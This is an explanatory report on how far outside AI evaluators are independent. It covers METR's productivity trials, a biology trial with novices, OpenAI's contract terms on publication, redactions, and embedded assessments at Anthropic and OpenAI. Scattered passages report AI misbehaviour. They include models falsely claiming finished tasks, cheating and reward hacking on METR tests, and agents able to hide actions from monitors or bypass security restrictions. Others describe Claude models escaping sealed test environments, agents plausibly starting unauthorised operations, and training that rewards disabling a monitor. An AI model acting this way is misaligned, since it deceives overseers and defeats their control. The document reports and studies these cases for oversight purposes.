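Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes. The programmers were too optimistic about the tools, knew their projects extremely well, and worked on very large bodies of code. The AI was also unreliable and lacked the unwritten knowledge the programmers had built up over years. The programmers accepted less than 44% of the code it suggested. Someone starting a small project in an unfamiliar language might well have worked faster with the same tools.

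### Why companies' own trials gave different answers

Researchers with ties to the companies that make such tools have found the opposite. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), Google tested three AI features on 96 of its own engineers and estimated that they finished about 21% faster with them, with a wide confidence interval. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, tested GitHub's coding assistant Copilot in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. According to Becker and colleagues, the study found a speedup of 56%.

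The trials addressed different questions, so all three results could be correct, and the differences between them need not come from who paid. The Copilot trial gave everyone the same short exercise, writing a simple web server from scratch. The training data of AI models probably includes many such programs. Google also set a fixed task, though a more complex one. METR let people work on their own projects, where they needed less help and the AI had more to misunderstand.

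A company can therefore get a flattering answer, without distorting any data, by studying the situation in which its product works best. It may not intend to, since fixed tasks are cheaper and easier to compare, which is a good reason to choose them whoever pays.

The METR paper names no outside funder in its acknowledgements, and METR gets most of its funding from donations. A company that sells coding tools had little reason to commission the trial. Programmers already believed that AI saved them a fifth of their time, so a careful measurement was more likely to disappoint than to help sales. A company that only uses the tools would have more reason to want an accurate answer.

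METR ran its study because it wants to know how much AI speeds up AI research. If AI makes that research much faster, society could have less time to prepare for dangerous systems. A large speedup would have supported that concern, but METR found a slowdown and published it.

### METR's second attempt

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 participants, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

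METR considers these figures unreliable. Many programmers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The trial probably missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI, so METR thinks the true speedup was larger.

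METR believes that lower pay also drove some people away from the second trial, which paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first. At the original rate, the first trial's roughly 490 hours of work would have cost about $74,000. METR is now considering shorter experiments, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks like those in the company trials. Fixed tasks would sacrifice some of the realism that made the first trial distinctive.

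The 19% slowdown is thus a finding about early 2025, and METR believes AI tools were more helpful by early 2026. An independent evaluator that keeps asking the same question can correct the public's impression of its earlier work.

### Can AI help novices in a biology laboratory?

Developers worry that a chatbot could teach an amateur to make a dangerous virus. OpenAI has asked biologists to assess this risk for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The biologists used a version that answers any request, tried out their own scenarios, and estimated how much the model would help a novice. Their estimates were informed opinions, and no novices attempted the work as part of the assessment.

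*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

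The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless or low-risk, and the tasks did not connect into a usable whole. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. The companies' filters for dangerous biology questions were off.

The main outcome was success at the three central tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

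The trial provides only weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected it only about 36% of the time. When the researchers combined all five tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, and a very large average benefit looks unlikely for those models and users.

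Experts overestimated the effect here too. In a separate forecasting survey, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. This is some reason to be cautious about the expert judgements that developers collect, because experts who score a model's advice may find it easier to follow than a novice would.

### Who wanted the biology trial?

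The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation funded the trial. AI companies therefore helped fund it, at least indirectly, through the forum. Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help designing and running the study. One of the two senior authors works at METR. The trial does not fit neatly into either the contracted or the independent category.

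The forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board, which advised on the design and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design or how the team carried it out. But a seat on the board that approves publication still gives a funder some influence, even with only one vote in ten.

Developers had good reasons to want this study. Their safety frameworks depend on whether a model gives novices substantial help, which multiple-choice questions cannot settle. A reassuring result would make it easier to release models, and an alarming one would show developers that they needed stronger safeguards. Their interest explains why this trial received industry money and METR's trial apparently did not, but it doesn't make the result suspect.

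The researchers took unusual care to prevent bias, and their precautions work against bias from sponsors and researchers alike. They registered the main outcome in advance, an independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The researchers lowered the standard for success at one task after the trial ended but before they knew which group each person was in, because participants had received only small amounts of material.

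The models were the trial's main limitation. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, when the trial was more than two-thirds over, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. One reason may be the amount of work involved. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions and spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory in total, roughly 46 times as long as the programmers in METR's first trial spent on their tasks.

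### Present harms or extreme risks?

Critics say that developers steer evaluators away from harms their products already cause. The evidence partly supports this. Developers write little about bias, privacy or labour in their reports, the outside tests they organise are mostly about severe future risks, and some of their employees admit that companies avoid awkward subjects.

It is harder to show that developers changed what evaluators wanted to study. METR, Apollo and SecureBio specialise in severe risks, and donors support them for that reason. Developers can also reasonably use outside evaluators where access before release matters most. Anyone can test a public chatbot for stereotypes, and many people do, as the hundreds of outside results on bias show. This division of labour could arise even if no developer discouraged any study.

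The criticism is strongest for environmental impact and working conditions. Developers hold the necessary figures, and several now publish less on energy and emissions than they used to. They can keep these subjects off the agenda by withholding the data, without having to influence an evaluator.

Others accuse philanthropists of spending too much on extreme risks. Open Philanthropy clearly favoured these risks in its call for benchmarks. Its usual minimum grant of $200,000 was also more than three times the $63,000 that Founders Pledge gave the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the study of social impacts. But this compares only one decision by each of two grantmakers, and a fair comparison would need the total spending on each subject. Philanthropists also fund some research on present harms. One of Reuel's co-authors, for example, acknowledges support from the MacArthur Foundation and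 Schmidt Sciences, along with OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

Spending is also a poor measure of how much a funder cares about a subject. Thousands of hours in a biology laboratory cost far more than running a set of questions about stereotypes through a public chatbot, so a funder that cared equally about both subjects would still spend more on biology. Grant figures cannot show whether it spends too much, because that depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much weight it should get relative to harms that people suffer today.

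Evaluators could provide better evidence about steering by publishing the questions they proposed to developers and identifying the ones developers turned down. Readers could then see whether the refusals followed a pattern. No evaluator appears to publish such a list, and an assessor bound by the confidentiality terms in OpenAI's published contract excerpts might need the company's permission to do so.

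## What may each kind of evaluator publish?

An evaluator with an access agreement often needs the developer's permission to publish its findings, even if it takes no money. Contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025 show how such terms can work.

### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI's publication clause lets the assessor use its work in research and academic papers, provided the use is not commercial and does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without prior written permission. The assessor must also submit anything it wants to publish for "review and approval in writing", so it cannot treat silence as consent. The published text sets no deadline for OpenAI to answer and does not limit its reasons for refusing, although the full contracts may.

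The same clause mentions work that OpenAI "licenses back" to the assessor. This suggests that under some contracts OpenAI owns what the assessor produces, and the assessor needs a licence to use its own results.

The confidentiality clause covers both what the assessor learns about OpenAI during the job and the "Supplier Work Product", which presumably means whatever the assessor produces under the contract. An assessor's own measurements are therefore confidential as soon as it makes them. The clause exempts information that is already public, that the assessor already had, or that it received legitimately from someone else.

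Results from unreleased models are confidential too. The contract defines these models to include "versions and snapshots" that the general public doesn't have on the planned publication date. Developers save many snapshots, or checkpoints, while training a model. Results from an earlier checkpoint stay confidential even if OpenAI releases a later version under the same name.

Another excerpt is less restrictive and lets the researcher publish noncommercial work without approval if the results come from a generally available version. It refers to a "Researcher" instead of a "Supplier", so it probably comes from a different kind of contract.

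### A fault in a checkpoint

Suppose an assessor receives checkpoint A in March. In 30 of 200 test runs (15%), the model falsely claims to have finished a task. OpenAI trains the model further and releases version B in April. The assessor repeats the test on B, finds false claims in 10 of 200 runs (5%), and wants to publish in May.

| What the assessor wants to publish | "Supplier" terms | "Researcher" terms |
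|---|---|---|
| A made false claims in 15% of runs | Needs permission | Needs permission |
| B makes false claims in 5% of runs | Needs permission if the assessor tested B under the contract | Free to publish |
| The rate fell from 15% to 5% before release | Needs permission | Needs permission |
| What OpenAI said privately about how it trained B | Needs permission | Needs permission |
| Test questions that the assessor wrote before signing | Free to publish | Free to publish |

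Under the researcher terms, a researcher no longer needs permission after two years unless the information is a trade secret. The supplier terms are stricter about version B because they make the assessor's work confidential whichever model it concerns. Someone who had never signed a contract could run the same test on B and publish the 5% figure without permission.

If OpenAI had released A unchanged, A would no longer count as unreleased in May. A researcher could then publish the 15% freely, but a supplier would still need approval.

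The result for A may still matter after the release of B, because a reader who sees only B's 5% would not know that the figure had fallen from 15%. Such a fall could mean that OpenAI fixed the fault, or that the model became better at hiding it. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

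An evaluation can involve several versions of a model within days. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. OpenAI said on 11 November that the second was final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected the results and said that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR submitted a draft report for review on 14 November.

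The published report includes some results from the early checkpoint, such as three failed attempts at each of two long programming tasks. OpenAI therefore sometimes lets evaluators publish findings about unreleased versions. These findings were reassuring because they suggested that the model was no better at such tasks than GPT-5.

### OpenAI's reasons for reviewing reports

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidentiality and check factual accuracy. It argues that confidentiality agreements allow it to share non-public information with assessors.

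Both reasons make sense. Evaluators see technical details that competitors would like to have, and METR calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks. Developers also know things about a model that evaluators may not, such as the bug in the November checkpoint. But a developer doesn't need the power to stop publication to correct an error, because it can send comments.

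It is harder to separate trade secrets from evidence about safety. The amount of computing power used to train a model, for example, is commercially sensitive but also helps an evaluator judge how capable the model is likely to be. A person familiar with past dealings with the developers told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Publication rights were still under negotiation in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

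For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR and OpenAI informally agreed that OpenAI's review would check only for confidential information and would not approve conclusions about safety. METR could publish anything that relied only on access the public had by then, but it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. For this reason, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The same terms applied to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

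### What changed in METR's reports on OpenAI

METR made some redactions to its August 2025 report on GPT-5 during OpenAI's review. Lucas Sato of METR listed them on LessWrong when a reader asked. METR had removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI, and details of the "assurance checklist". Sato wrote that none of this affected the report's conclusions or tone.

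The checklist is a set of questions for the developer about things METR cannot test itself, such as whether training gave the model a reason to hide its reasoning. METR's conclusions depend partly on the answers, so if METR can publish only a summary, readers have to trust the summary as well as the answers.

METR says OpenAI's review of the gpt-oss report led to one material edit. OpenAI had run experiments on whether someone could retrain gpt-oss for dangerous purposes. Among other things, METR recommended that OpenAI set clear criteria for when a model counts as having "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. METR's draft report discussed OpenAI's response by comparing the published paper on the experiments with an earlier version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it regards drafts as confidential.

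The edit did not change METR's conclusions or criticism. In the published review, METR still points out that OpenAI has not disclosed its criteria. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks but did not share them. However, the edit removed evidence about the only urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had not fully carried out, so readers have less information to judge whether METR's criticism was right.

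Unflattering findings can pass OpenAI's review. Its communications and legal teams both had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report, which states that METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The cheating made the main result almost meaningless. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

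These reports don't show what OpenAI would do with an alarming conclusion. METR found that neither GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nor GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the dangerous abilities it was looking for, and in its gpt-oss review it did not judge whether the model was safe to release. The public also sees only the reports that OpenAI approved. If OpenAI had blocked one, the evaluator might not be allowed to say so.

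### Reviewing Anthropic's redactions

An outside evaluator can also check what a developer removes from its own report. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It gave METR both the full and redacted versions and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ from earlier ones, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and to avoid disclosing commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons applied to the removed passages, and confirmed that the public version marked each redaction where it occurred.

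METR asked for one change. Anthropic had removed its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, which METR's view of the risk depended on. Anthropic then added a description of the information it had shared with METR, which included an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into training Opus 4. The estimate itself remained secret, which METR thought appropriate, and METR could not directly verify it.

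Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR was allowed to describe this exchange, although it could not publish Anthropic's checklist answers.

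Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a mutual confidentiality agreement and made no changes. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, so Anthropic had little reason to object. But METR's text also lists three significant disagreements, including METR's view that Anthropic had overstated how well it could rule out its model behaving differently during tests.

A review like this gives the public some assurance about text it cannot read, but only if the evaluator sees the original and can say publicly that a redaction is unjustified. METR has reviewed several later risk reports from Anthropic, most recently in its updates of October and November 2026.

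### The Frontier Risk Report

METR obtained more freedom for a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored these models.

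METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but they received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

The companies still had considerable influence over the evidence. They could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that the redactions removed some interesting details that supported its main claims.

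A company could also leave the project without public notice if it had not yet approved the release of its information. METR offered this option to maintain good relations with the companies. As a result, readers cannot tell whether the four companies in the report were the only ones that took part. If the company with the worst results had left, the remaining results would make the industry look safer than it was.

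METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried to avoid prompting comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but readers choosing between companies' products might have found the comparisons useful. METR stands by its conclusions, including that agents at the time could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but not ones that would be hard to stop.

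These terms did not become standard. About a month later, METR published its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation under the old arrangement, with OpenAI's approval. A report on a single model contains information from only one developer, so the developer may feel it has more to lose.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The terms for the August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident fell between these two arrangements. The team of three, which included Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits.

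OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators and OpenAI tried to agree on how to describe each redaction, and a statement at the front of the report says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

Some of the redactions made the analysis harder for readers to check. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and some information about how it had trained and used the main model involved.

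Reuters reported that OpenAI redacted non-public information, and that METR and Redwood themselves edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity and tone" based on OpenAI's feedback. The investigators give the same account, and add that they also made corrections.

Feedback can influence a report even when the evaluator is free to reject it. The investigators write that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims. By contrast, METR reported in its evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's review led to no changes in tone.

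The limits on time and scope may have mattered more than the editing, because even an evaluator with complete editorial freedom could not have published findings on questions it had no chance to study. Fortune (2026) reported that many commentators asked why the investigators had only six days and why OpenAI had confined them to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not ask them to assess its safeguards, its own investigation, or related incidents before and after the attack.

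OpenAI first offered the investigators two days, then invited them back twice after they pointed out problems with the data. They received a much more complete set of records on the third visit.

### What evaluators can say outside their reports

Secrecy also limits what evaluators can say in interviews, talks and casual conversations. Under the internal rules METR described in February 2026, only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which developer it comes from, and they use a codename even among themselves. The rules also bar staff from basing comments about AI companies on non-public information.

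The policy also asks staff to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has anything close to a certain ability, because someone might take them as hints about models METR has seen. Even confirming that METR does not have access to a model can reveal something.

These precautions are sensible for an organisation that works with competing companies, but they restrict some of the best-informed people in the field. Outsiders are free to speculate about what a company is hiding, and a METR employee who knows they are wrong may not be allowed to correct them. The employee may still be bound by confidentiality after moving to a university, at least for trade secrets.

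### Researchers who test public models

Researchers who test a released model without an access agreement do not need the developer's approval to publish. Neither does METR when it evaluates a model without the developer's involvement, as it did with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

Researchers can also publish findings about the internals of open-weight models. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Developers who release their weights face more criticism they haven't approved than those who keep them private. A lack of critical reports about a closed model's internals is therefore weak evidence of its quality.

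These researchers customarily wait about 90 days before publishing a security flaw, so that the developer can fix it. The developer can't veto publication, so the wait resembles the week's notice in the Frontier Risk Report more than OpenAI's right of approval. Ordinary test scores usually need no such delay, because publishing them doesn't help anyone attack the system.

The custom works less well when a fix is impossible. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so a detailed report may remain useful to attackers indefinitely. Publishing how often an attack works but leaving out the exact prompts protects the public, but it makes the result harder for others to check. Developers cite the same trade-off for their redactions.

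Anti-hacking laws and the developer's terms of service can also deter publication, because a paper on how to bypass a model's safeguards shows that its author has done so. Large universities may have lawyers who can assess this risk, but someone working alone may leave out the most serious finding.

Universities generally protect the right to publish, which students also need for their theses. Many refuse research contracts that let a sponsor veto a paper, though they commonly accept a short delay so that the sponsor can check for confidential information or apply for a patent. A university with such a policy might accept OpenAI's researcher terms for work on released models but would probably object to the supplier terms, under which OpenAI can refuse approval to publish.

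Universities set some limits on what their researchers can publish. Studies that involve people usually need approval from an ethics board, which may restrict what researchers publish about the participants. A university might also ask researchers to withhold details that could help someone make a weapon. These limits can delay or shorten a paper about an AI model, but they aren't meant to protect the model's developer.

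Funders' rules vary more. American federal agencies require researchers to make papers from funded work publicly available. Private funders can have a say in publication, as the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio did in the biology trial with novices. Researchers may avoid a subject that could displease a funder, even if the grant places no limits on publication.

### Government institutes

A publicly funded evaluator may still have reason to withhold results. The American institute, CAISI, depends on voluntary agreements with companies, which according to Tech Policy Press now include Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. If an institute in this position publishes something a company dislikes, it may find it harder to get that company's next model. The article, an opinion piece, argues that CAISI is not independent of industry influence, partly for this reason.

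Companies can refuse to submit a model for evaluation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. An institute that is refused a model has nothing to publish about it until after its release.

Governments also have their own reasons for secrecy. An institute that finds a model helpful for making biological weapons may not want to explain exactly how, and it cannot publish classified evidence. American freedom of information law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so a journalist who asks a government agency for a company's test results may not get them.

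The Trump administration told technology companies at a meeting that it would not publish its new framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, according to people familiar with the meeting who spoke to Semafor. Organisations on the left and right asked for its release. Without the text, the public cannot check what the government may publish about a model or whether the developer can object.

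Government institutes have much more freedom to publish evaluations of models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's. CAISI would have needed an American company's cooperation to produce a report like its DeepSeek evaluation about that company's unreleased model. Published evaluations may therefore be harsher on foreign open-weight models than on American closed ones, even if CAISI's staff apply the same standards to both.

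## What do evaluators gain and give up by working inside a developer?

Embedded evaluators work inside the company whose models they assess, usually in its offices, where they can examine internal systems, read documents and talk to staff. This lets them study how the company uses its own AI agents, which is very hard to do from outside. But they also learn things the company wants to keep secret, which gives it a reason to control whom it lets in and what they publish.

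### What evaluators have found on site

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first embedded assessment to March 2026. For that assessment, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

A similar exercise at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to bypass security restrictions and act with the user's full permissions. These were faults in the software around the model, so someone who only questioned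 the model from outside would probably have missed them. OpenAI told the researchers it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this.

Charnock and colleagues also expect that working inside a developer would let sensitive material stay in the building, under better physical security than a remote test allows. They expect evaluators who already know the company's systems to be able to follow up on a surprising result and start work sooner after an incident. In the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. A team with standing access might have been able to do both.

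In return for access, the METR and Redwood researchers accepted strict conditions at OpenAI. Someone accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them never left the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not disclose the redactions on their own, although they said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. The short summary keeps the details from attackers, but its readers know much less than OpenAI about how serious the problems were.

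### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in September 2026 that his company would bring in embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did. He argued that they were key to verifying that AI companies follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

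The pledges left most of the terms open. OpenAI filled in some of them on 22 September, when it published a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. As Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity, and it must include its assumptions and the remaining risks. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the safety case's conditions, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wants developers to have time to fix problems before publication and the right to request redactions.

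Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter that month. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. According to Reuters, the signatories want evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to AI companies, and be protected from retaliation.

According to the letter, embedded evaluators should also have no other significant business with the company they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this condition with Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, so a critical report by Faculty could put more of Accenture's income at risk than the evaluation fee.

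### Negotiations over publication

Amodei had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish.

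The companies worried that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR later reached agreements with both companies, so if the companies adopted the ban on simultaneous work, it presumably applies to individuals and not to whole organisations.

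Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and would redact only confidential information. It said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

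Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story, that it wanted to approve some evaluators' reports. One source told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have evolved by 8 October. The sources are anonymous, and without seeing the draft contracts, outsiders cannot tell how much either company conceded.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. CNA reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Not knowing the architecture could limit some technical work, because methods for studying a model's internals may depend on it.

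Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these in public as long as it does not reveal the withheld text. METR may need this right soon, because it is investigating how Claude models got out of test environments that should have been sealed and into outside organisations' systems.

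The source for these terms is Anthropic's announcement. METR did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and its list of updates up to 5 November includes no post on the agreement.

METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Limited, for narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve it | SecureBio |
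| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Starting with a small job lets Anthropic find out whether an evaluator can keep information confidential before sharing more. However, an evaluator that hopes for more access has a reason to please Anthropic, much like a contractor hoping for another contract. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by publishing its criteria for expanding access and basing them on how evaluators handle confidential material, regardless of their conclusions.

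Anthropic is also talking to other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI was under legal and political pressure by then. California sued the company that week, and ITPro reported that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

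Apollo will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment, or the controls on them. It will test four claims by OpenAI:

- Training did not give models a reason to attempt subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. METR will set its own priorities within that run. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this study is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

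Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work in which Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). A follow-up of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027, with information on how the test results affect release decisions. Without that information, Transluce could find that a test works very well and still not know whether OpenAI acts on the results.

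Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training and help OpenAI fix faults. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. This work could make the models safer, but it resembles consulting more than an independent check. The newsletter also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that might sell itself to OpenAI has a potential conflict of interest, although the refusal suggests Goodfire is not eager to sell.

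The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's. "Not reported" means press coverage does not mention the term, though the contract may include it.

| Evaluator and developer | Staff | Duration | Access | Who sets the scope? | Publication rights | Permitted redactions | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Not reported | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams | Not reported; METR controls its methods | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Narrowly defined; METR can challenge them publicly | None, by METR's policy |
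| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not reported | Not reported | Limited | Not reported; one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve | Not reported | Not reported |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Not reported | Not reported | More limited than METR's | Not reported | More limited than METR's | Not reported | Anthropic pays |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; approved staff | Both, by agreement | Two public reports | Confidential information, including evidence | Not reported |
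| METR at OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Both, by agreement; METR sets priorities within the run | Can publish findings | Confidential information | None, by METR's policy |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not reported | 6 weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and their results; approved staff | Both, by agreement | Can publish findings, but not results on internal-only models | Confidential information | Not reported |
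| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Models' internals during training | Both, by agreement | Can publish some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential information | Not reported |

Payment is the least clear of these terms, since Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire may or may not have accepted money from OpenAI for this work.

### Apollo's terms on redaction

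Apollo has described its terms in more detail than the other assessors at OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), an essential part of the agreement is that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims, and will list the questions it could not assess.

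OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Suppose Apollo finds that one training exercise rewarded a model for switching off a monitor. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the design of the exercise and the size of the reward, because both reveal how OpenAI trains models, but it could not ask Apollo to drop the finding for making OpenAI look bad. Readers would learn that the problem existed and that some of the evidence had been removed at OpenAI's request, but they would have to trust Apollo on how serious the problem was.

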